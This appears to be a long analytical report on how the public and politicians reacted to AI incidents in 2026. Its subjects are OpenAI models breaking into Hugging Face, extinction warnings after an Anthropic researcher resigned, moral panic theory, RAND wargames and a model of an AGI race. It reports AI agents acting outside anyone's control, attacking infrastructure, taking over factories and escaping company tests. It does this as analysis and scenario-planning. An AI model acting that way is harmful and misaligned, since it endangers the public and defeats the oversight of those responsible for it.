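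Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the July incident. In May, 71 per cent said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a figure of 64 per cent from an AP-NORC Center poll in late September. The two polls used different samples and questions, so they can't establish that concern fell, but they give no sign that it rose. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

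Support for regulation was also high before July. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns on AI policy, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Quinnipiac found something similar in September, when 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac also found that 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

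The share of workers who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete did rise, by 7 points in a year to 27 per cent, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). But that fear is about employment, and the rise could have happened at any time in those 12 months. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported a July survey in which 56 per cent of voters viewed AI favourably, though people can like a technology and still want rules for it.

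Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the July incident. By then Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar break-ins, and prominent people in the industry were warning of disaster. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The best test would compare answers to the same question in June and in August, before most of the warnings.

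Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. The incident does not seem to have convinced most people that AI acting alone is the greater danger.

### Neither a rally nor a public backlash

Nobody in government gained visible support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 31 per cent of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI in late September and 67 per cent disapproved. Neither party benefited much, with 23 per cent saying the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 per cent choosing the Republicans and 39 per cent trusting neither. Approval of Congress was 14 per cent in October (Brenan, 2026, *Record Lows Say Congressional Incumbents Deserve Reelection*).

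Mueller's conditions would predict this for an accident at an American company. There was no foreign enemy, and the White House did not answer the Washington Examiner's request for comment, so it gave patriots no action to support. But the case tests the theory only weakly, because people cannot rally in response to an event they have not noticed.

Most Americans may indeed have missed the incident. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified when they learned of it. In an earlier round, participants had dismissed talk of future dangers as implausible fearmongering. A similar argument was much more persuasive when it included the story of the break-in, though Engagious had also removed criticism of AI company leaders that conservatives found unconvincing, which may explain part of the improvement.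 Focus groups do not represent the country, but these suggest that the public stayed calm more because it had not noticed the incident than because it had considered the danger and judged it small.

The lack of visible harm helps explain this. Television crews had no wreckage to film and no bereaved families to interview. Even the victim was forgiving. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the same models had shut down a hospital's intensive care unit, patients' relatives would have been much less forgiving, and OpenAI's slow disclosures would probably have drawn the kind of anger Cruise faced.

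People who worked on AI reacted strongly despite the small amount of harm because they judged the incident by the capabilities the models had shown. It therefore alarmed many elites without becoming a focusing event for the wider public.

The break-in of July 2026 could still affect how people assign blame later, as Spain's part in the Iraq war did after the Madrid bombings. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" the following month. If an escaped AI model one day kills people, voters will be able to point to the break-in and ask what the companies and Congress did afterward.

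## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the charge of panic

Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a researcher resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The resignation drew far more public attention than the break-in had, though there had been no new accident, and many people dismissed the warning as hysteria. Sociologists' criteria for a moral panic help describe what happened next, but they can't show whether the fear was excessive, because experts disagree about the size of the danger.

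### The resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after about three years training new models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and said that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by 2030. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

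Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence safe. He said he thought present models posed little risk, but feared future ones that could improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that without better safeguards a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

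Coxon's post passed 150 million views, while a very similar earlier post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference mainly to timing, as most Americans had turned against new data centres that spring and already distrusted the industry. He also thinks an availability cascade may have helped, and notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

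Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warnings a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the resignation an "op" to promote Anthropic's products and win rules that would hurt its rivals. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

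On the left, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argued that talk of extinction helped executives avoid questions about data centres and weapons. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) warned that overstating what AI can do encourages hospitals and armies to rely on it before it is ready.

### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

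Four of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria depend on how people behave, so we can check them without knowing how dangerous AI is.

Concern rose among politicians. By The Daily Wire's count, 22 governors and members of Congress responded to Coxon's post by calling for regulation. It is harder to tell how far the public shared their concern, because a view of a post can mean only that someone scrolled past it. Quinnipiac's polls found no large rise between March and September in the share of Americans who expected AI to harm their daily lives.

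There was plenty of *hostility*, but people disagreed about who the enemy was. Representative Pramila Jayapal wanted to push out the executives responsible for dangerous models. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the researchers' language "deranged" and told readers they should be angry with the companies. The Daily Wire cast Anthropic and left-wing politicians as the villains. Most of these targets could also defend themselves well, unlike Cohen's teenagers, so the September reaction fits this criterion only loosely.

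*Consensus* was partial too. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development. But only three of the 22 politicians on The Daily Wire's list were Republicans, and the Pentagon rejected the warning. People agreed more widely that AI companies needed restraint. Newport doesn't believe systems like today's can become superintelligent, yet he suggested Congress should act. Even The Daily Wire opposed letting AI companies operate without any rules.

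The evidence on *volatility* is mixed. The reaction erupted within a day, although the mathematician Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. It had not clearly subsided by early December, when members of Congress were still proposing strong bills on AI. Even if the reaction produced a lasting law, it could still have been a panic. Garland observes that panics over drugs and sex offenders left behind systems of supervision that outlived the alarm.

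Garland thinks the five criteria omit an important feature of moral panics, that people treat the event as a symptom of a wider moral decline. By that measure, the September reaction looks much more like a classic panic. Newport blamed a quasi-religious ideology in Silicon Valley, Lennard blamed "fascist billionaires", and The Daily Wire moved from AI safety to communism. Each was continuing an argument that began long before Coxon resigned.

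### The missing estimate

Judging *disproportion* means comparing the fear with the danger, but experts' estimates of the danger differ widely and do not all refer to the same event.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
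| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey | 5% (median) | Human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction |
| Gary Marcus, AI researcher | No realistic scenario known | AI killing all humans |

The right response depends heavily on which probability one accepts. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800 million. If the chance were one in a million, it would be 8,000, fewer than die on the world's roads in three days. A costly halt to AI development could be far too weak a response in the first case and a gross overreaction in the second. The experts cannot measure the probability, because nothing like this has happened before.

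Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Nobody would accept that risk from an airline, so if Hubinger is right, the public's reaction in September was too mild.

The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington raised the general problem in 1986, when he criticised a famous study that had treated British alarm about mugging in the 1970s as a moral panic. He argued that street robberies had been rising, and asked what a proportionate response would have been. Unless researchers can answer that, calling the reaction "disproportionate" only expresses their disapproval. Garland shares the doubt, though he thinks solid evidence sometimes brings people to broad agreement.

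Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defends disproportion as a criterion for moral panic, using American alarm over LSD in the 1960s as his example. He says his critics contradict themselves by claiming both that nobody can compare fear with harm and that the fear of LSD was reasonable. He also points out that alcohol could cause similar harms, including delusions and damage to unborn children, but provoked far less outrage at the time than LSD, which one official called a greater threat than the Vietnam War. Goode lists other clues to disproportion, such as false horror stories, extreme language and rare outcomes presented as typical.

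Some of those clues were present in September 2026. Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing to build a "death machine". Newport thought people were mistaking a narrow problem for a general one, because the agents in the summer's break-ins had hacking tools, few restrictions and days without supervision. OpenAI had checked tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no severe incidents. But people also use extreme language in a real emergency, and a rare failure can matter a great deal if companies are trying to build more systems like the ones that failed.

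Goode's comparison worked for LSD because doctors could observe what the drug and alcohol did to people, but there are no such observations for AI extinction. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the idea of moral panic fits modern technological risks badly, because experts make contradictory claims about them that nobody can resolve. AI extinction seems to be a risk of this kind, and calling the fear of it a moral panic assumes that the fear is out of proportion to the danger, which researchers don't know.

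Goode's point about contradiction also applies to the AI debate, where a sceptic can't consistently say that the probability of extinction is both unknowable and negligible. Axios wrote that the insiders' warnings were impossible to validate but that ignoring them would be reckless. Those two claims are compatible, because a danger can justify precautions before anyone has measured it.

### An inverted panic

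Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI case reverses the usual pattern of a moral panic in two ways. The executives and investors who sell the technology are raising the alarm, rather than outsiders such as bishops or editors. The folk devil is an imagined machine that combines many different products into a single, all-powerful "AI", rather than a marginal group of people. They think this helps the companies, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and because fear of it draws attention away from pollution, job losses and the use of artists' work without permission.

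Sellers have provoked panics before. Garland cites research on British producers of Acid House music, who tried to start a moral panic about the drug ecstasy at raves because the outrage would bring them free publicity. But while teenagers may buy a record because it shocks their parents, an AI company is less likely to win a bank as a customer by saying that a later version of its model might kill everyone.

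Coxon is a poor example of fear as marketing. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he was publicly calling that company irresponsible. AI stocks fell in the days after his post, and Trump's adviser David Sacks demanded that Anthropic pause its share offering until the claims had been investigated. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI companies were themselves "in full panic" because they feared losing control of the politics.

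The warnings may have a different effect in the long term. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer by convincing investors that their technology is immensely powerful. That is plausible, but investors could also see how fast the companies' sales were growing.

Jayapal, Newport and Coxon all blamed companies, so the claim that people had cast an imagined machine as the villain also fits September badly, though protesters do carry pictures of killer robots. Luccioni and LaCroix have a stronger point about the word "AI". A law aimed at "AI" in general could cover a small program that reads medical scans but miss the kind of unsupervised agent that caused the break-ins.

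### The technopanic argument

People who wanted fewer restrictions on technology had been making a related argument for years. In 2013 Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, published *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. He used "technopanic" to mean a moral panic about a new technology. Earlier generations had feared comic books and video games, and in the 2000s many American parents feared that sexual predators would find their children through social networks. Thierer argued that bad news sells, that older people idealise the past, and that campaigners and companies can profit from fear. He worried most that fear would lead governments to ban or restrict useful things before anyone had shown they were harmful. He preferred education and gradual adaptation.

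Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, applied similar ideas to warnings about extinction. In 2023 she described how campaign groups had tested phrases on the public to find which increased support for restricting AI. The Daily Wire made this kind of argument about Coxon, reporting that three groups had reposted his message within 15 minutes and that all three, or their affiliates, had received money on the advice of a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

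The reposts may mean that the groups were organised or that they follow the same few people online. Coxon denied having coordinated his resignation with anyone. Campaigns for seat belts and vaccines also test their messages, and whether or not the groups were organised, the funding is not evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

Thierer's history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it leaves out alarms that proved right, such as those about asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the people who fear superintelligence are also trying to build it, whereas most people who feared comic books had no experience making them. These builders may still be wrong, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how a society would defend itself. Gradual adaptation also works only if people survive the first serious mistake and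 can learn from it.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Lennard, Luccioni and LaCroix think fear of extinction diverts attention from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

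The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about extinction, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, in which people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

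This is good evidence that people can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A Senate committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend the same week on electricity bills, even if every senator worries about both. The experiments also took place in 2024 and measured reactions to a few headlines, not to weeks of coverage.

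The extinction warnings don't seem to have distracted people much from AI's everyday harms after Coxon's resignation, either. San Francisco halted data centre construction in October, and midterm candidates who campaigned on AI still talked mostly about those harms. The warnings may even have helped opponents of data centres by giving them another reason to distrust the industry.

### Speaking from inside the companies

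AI employees have unusually strong financial reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they receive any shares, so someone with doubts has a reason to wait.

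Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. This behaviour fits the theories of both Noelle-Neumann and Kuran. Hubinger and Marks spoke up soon after Coxon, followed by OpenAI employees, in a sequence that resembled Granovetter's thresholds. But more than a thousand AI employees had already signed the July letter about slowing down, and Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. Coxon probably did more to widen the audience for these warnings than to increase the number of people giving them.

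Hubinger and Marks also kept their jobs while agreeing with him, so people at Anthropic could evidently say in public that AI might cause extinction. If Marks is right that the most senior people are the most worried, an employee who thought the danger was exaggerated might have found it harder to speak up. Marcus accepts that Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues thought, but doubts that they all agreed. Outsiders would struggle to tell a unanimous company from one where the doubters kept quiet.

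Employees seem less free to discuss particular models than to state a personal probability of extinction, because explaining why a model is too dangerous to release may mean describing confidential test results. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back. These doubts were more relevant to an immediate decision than a ten-year estimate of extinction, but they reached the public through journalists.

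### Deniers and hysterics

Sceptics outside the companies, including a senior Pentagon official and writers at national publications, had no trouble finding an audience. But they faced the label "denier". Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to "be afraid". "Denier" usually means someone who rejects an established fact, such as human-made climate change. The break-ins were established by then, but a 10 per cent chance of extinction was not, so a person could accept that the break-ins had happened and still doubt the estimate. Newport had a different reason for saying less, writing that he had been trying to stop arguing against AI hype because it was exhausting.

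Coxon and people who shared his fears faced attacks on their character. The Daily Wire called Coxon an entry-level employee and a political operative. Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, was careful to reject Coxon's conclusion without attacking his character. He defended Coxon, pointing out that he had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years and that the Daily Wire gave no real evidence that he was a political operative.

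The attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 gave critics of AI companies another reason to be careful about what they said. Anyone who accused AI executives of gambling with human lives could expect to hear that such language encourages the next attacker. Coxon and Hubinger still spoke bluntly five months later. Others may have decided to say less, but it would be hard to know how many.

### How the word "panic" can end an argument

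Garland describes the charge of moral panic as a familiar move in public debate, and a useful one when the media exaggerate. But it can also replace the debate, because it is about people's state of mind and they can't answer it with facts about AI. An angry reply seems to confirm the charge, and even a calm one doesn't show that the danger is real.

The word "distraction" can work in the same way. One case in *Big bang, low bar* is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and dismissed such stories as "fearmongering". Whether the subject is a distraction depends on how likely the doomsday is, and calling it fearmongering skips that question. The editors would have been right if the odds of extinction were one in a billion, but at one in ten it would hardly be a distraction.

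Some decisions don't require an estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction. Cheng (2026) argues in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* that AI companies need more oversight whatever people think about extinction. Hubinger and Newport could both support independent checks on agents with hacking tools, although Hubinger fears superintelligence and Newport does not expect it from such systems. They would still disagree about halting all work on stronger models, since the case for a halt depends on the probability of extinction.

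Where the disagreement matters, a specific objection is more useful than a label. The Daily Wire argued that AI hackers could not cause mass deaths because most critical infrastructure has no connection to the internet, which engineers can check. Nuclear plants do isolate their most important controls, but many water and power companies have connected theirs. Isolation can also fail. In 2010, investigators found that the Stuxnet virus had reached isolated Iranian centrifuges, probably on USB sticks. After an AI disaster, a critic who thought an emergency law went too far could point to the systems attackers had failed to reach, and the law's supporters would have to answer with evidence about them.

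## Rehearsing a large AI disaster: company plans, exercises and proposals

Curi (2026) reported on 9 October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, including the public's anger. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

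### What the companies are preparing for

The planners assume Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after such an event but would struggle to do so. Many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on data centre construction, and nobody can take back the models people have already downloaded.

Much of the preparation is lobbying. Curi reports that executives see no chance of Congress regulating AI now but want to influence any laws it passes after a catastrophe, so they are hurrying to "educate" its members. In Kingdon's terms, they want their proposals ready when the policy window opens.

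OpenAI replied that its teams prepare by working through a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Hospitals and airlines also rehearse disasters, and a company that refused to would be reckless. But an AI company could, within the same month, cause the disaster, be the main witness to it and advise on the new law.

Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that the companies are repeating a thirty-year-old script about cyberattacks, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath, or fear of it, will make Washington act. He accepts that planning is useful but thinks these scenarios also serve as marketing aimed at Congress. One of his examples is a 1996 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the real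 war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks were the least effective part of Iran's response.

That record is a good reason to doubt the forecast of six to twelve months, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because the older predictions assumed attackers would need large teams of skilled people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, but expects AI to change the conditions that have limited them, some more than others.

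### What players chose in RAND's exercises

RAND now rehearses AI disasters with the kind of people who would have to respond to them. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of these simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in the spring of 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players acting as the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

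The players first learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to advise the president, and their advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's place in it |
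|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| AI agents acting alone | Lock down networks quickly to stop them spreading | Necessary partner |

A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for China's help in shutting down networks. The players therefore wanted the government to get much better at tracing AI attacks. They also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

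In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons. Players in every run wanted to counterattack but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in two runs discussed how the public would react. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

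Two findings suggest how an overreaction could begin. Players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In every run, even when runaway AI had caused the disaster, at least some players called for more AI development, arguing that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI.

The exercises provide little evidence about rallies or silenced dissent, because every player took the role of an official in a closed meeting, and nobody played an opposition leader, a journalist or an AI executive. Players at an event about AGI may also suspect AI sooner than real officials would. The designers revealed the cause after a week, but real investigators might not find it that quickly.

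Other exercises have covered different causes. A second *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and starts a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In Canada a research institute and the government's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of the US House of Representatives practised responding to Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

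Rehearsals help officials respond faster, but they may also influence whom officials suspect. After the 2004 Madrid bombings, Spanish ministers first suspected ETA because they had fought it for decades. A legislator whose only rehearsal featured China may likewise suspect China first in a blackout.

### Would a warning shot help?

Some people who want AI development to stop think a limited disaster might finally persuade governments. Deaths alone would probably not be enough. To slow AI development, the event would have to meet most of these conditions:

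- It happens early enough for governments to act on it.
- It is vivid.
- It is sudden, so that people do not get used to the harm by degrees.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- People believe AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
- It turns them against further AI development instead of making them want better AI.
- Someone has a workable policy ready.

A cyberattack on infrastructure, which the executives consider most likely, could be vivid, because people notice disruption to their own lives. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. A technically more impressive attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security industry took much notice.

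People would also readily believe that AI had played a part, because hackers already use it. But a cyberattack would be less likely to surprise them after years of warnings and smaller attacks. If a foreign government was responsible, people would blame that government rather than AI, and companies would say that only better AI could stop the next attack. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals already think this about the misuse of downloadable models. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to increase spending on defensive AI than to slow AI development, at least until repeated attacks convince people that the defences don't work.

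A pandemic would be even more frightening, but it could be impossible to prove that AI had helped start it. Governments would also want to use AI to help find a vaccine.

Critics of waiting for a warning shot add that people only recognise one if they already understand the danger. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while the family of a well-known patient suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Near misses can even reassure people, because doubters can point out that nothing terrible happened.

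This argument is convincing about public opinion, but engineers can learn from an accident that the public ignores or misunderstands. The reforms after Three Mile Island, for example, depended on knowing how a valve had failed.

Some people are more hopeful and think politicians don't need a disaster to act on AI. Concern about AI grew quickly in 2026 without one, and politicians might act because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Those who hold this view point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, however, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. Their leaders feared for their own lives and said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they didn't trust each other and couldn't agree on terms.

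Fear alone is not enough to produce international agreements. Past cases suggest that five things help: an institution that can bring governments together, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, shared political interests, and a practical remedy. Chernobyl led to treaties within months largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed.

The response to ozone depletion is an even better example of preparation. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations agency had already prepared a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and countries have since phased out 98 per cent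 of the harmful chemicals.

AI has no comparable institution, and no company has a profitable substitute for the most powerful models. An AI disaster could easily cross borders, but if the United States and China blamed each other for it, their interests would diverge just when they needed an agreement.

### A race that disaster does not slow

Leaders who believed a warning might still ignore it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a limited disaster would not slow a race between two countries to build AGI. The model uses five quantities:

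- V is the value of safe AGI.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the country that comes second.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country.
- I is the cost of deploying the system.

The country that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the country that follows can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it. A country deploys first if it expects to do better that way than by following. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of going first:

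(1 − 2S)πV − I

D has disappeared. However terrible the catastrophe would be, it does not affect the decision.

The table shows an example in which the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI is worth 20, deployment costs 10, and a country's own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

| What the country does | Expected result if a catastrophe costs 100 | Expected result if a catastrophe costs 200 |
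|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | −14 | −34 |
| Lets an equally careful rival deploy | −20 | −40 |
| Lets a less careful rival deploy (75% chance of safety) | −25 | −50 |

A country that deploys first loses 14, but it loses 20 if it lets an equally careful rival deploy first. If a warning shot convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, deploying first is still better by 6. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss, and this range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

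The bottom row shows how a disaster could speed up the race. For a country that thinks its rival is less careful, the gain from going first rises from 11 to 16 after the warning shot, because the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep the technology out of its rival's hands.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on assumptions that a disaster could change. If neither country deploys, both get 0, which is better than any outcome in the table. Tan leaves that choice out because he assumes the rival is already going ahead. He acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable when the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the winner's gain, but he replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, while his model covers a race already under way. A real race, however, has no single moment after which stopping is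 impossible. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, well after the race had begun. Like Abraham, Kavner and Moon, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Both countries would also learn something about safety from a disaster, whereas in Tan's model it changes only their estimate of the cost. If it convinced them that their systems had a 40 per cent chance of being safe, not 80, the expected payoff from going first would be 2 lower than from following (0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2), and both would wait. So a warning shot could slow the race even in Tan's model.

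If an American system failed, Americans would find it harder to believe that they were the careful ones, whereas an accident in China could strengthen that belief and make them hurry.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. If the country that came second kept 40 per cent of the prize and a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, the suicide region in this example would disappear. Companies today share the market for AI, though a lasting military advantage would be harder to share.

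Tan concludes that a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers put down a large deposit that they would lose if they deployed an unsafe system. In the example, a 20 per cent chance of losing a deposit of 50 would cost the first country 10 on average, more than the 6 it gains by going first, so it would wait. But no company could afford a deposit as large as the cost of a global catastrophe, and each government would have to trust the other to collect one.

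### One blackout, three culprits

The RAND players disagreed about what to do because they suspected different attackers, and voters would probably disagree for the same reason. Suppose that in February 2027, with Donald Trump as president and Democrats in control of Congress, the power fails across the north-eastern United States for six days and 300 people die. The predictions below are untested inferences from the earlier cases.

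Suppose first that an AI model escaped from an American company's tests and damaged the grid. Trump would probably gain no support, because there would be no foreign enemy and his opponents would quote his arguments against slowing AI development. Democrats who had called for stricter rules might gain a little. Most people would blame the company first, and the break-ins of 2026 would make it hard for it to claim that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

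In that first week, calling for a halt would be much easier than arguing that poor maintenance had made the blackout worse, or that switching off AI in hospitals would lead to deaths. The company's engineers might know the most about both questions, but they would sound as if they were defending their employer.

Congress might then stop companies from training more powerful models, or require them to get a licence first. One of RAND's eight hypothetical futures, "The Corked Bottle", is an extreme version in which the world halts AGI development after a large AI malfunction. A complete ban on AI seems unlikely when so many businesses use it. Strict licensing is more plausible, but it could leave the market to a few companies rich enough to comply.

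Suppose a criminal caused the same blackout with a freely downloadable model. Trump might gain some support if the police caught the culprit quickly, especially if the culprit was foreign. People would also blame whoever had released the model. Defending open models would be the risky position, because it could sound like defending the killer's weapon. A security researcher who used such models to protect hospitals would have a strong argument for them but would struggle to persuade people.

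Companies that sell access to closed models could then offer their expertise and support a ban on open ones, which would also remove some of their competitors. A few firms would control more of AI development. If the power company had ignored a flaw it knew about, a law aimed only at open models would partly misplace the blame.

The reaction would be very different if the Chinese military had attacked the grid. Mueller's conditions suggest that Trump's approval would probably rise. But firm opposition would keep the rise far smaller than Bush's in 2001, as it did in the pandemic. Democrats could also ask why the grid had been so easy to attack.

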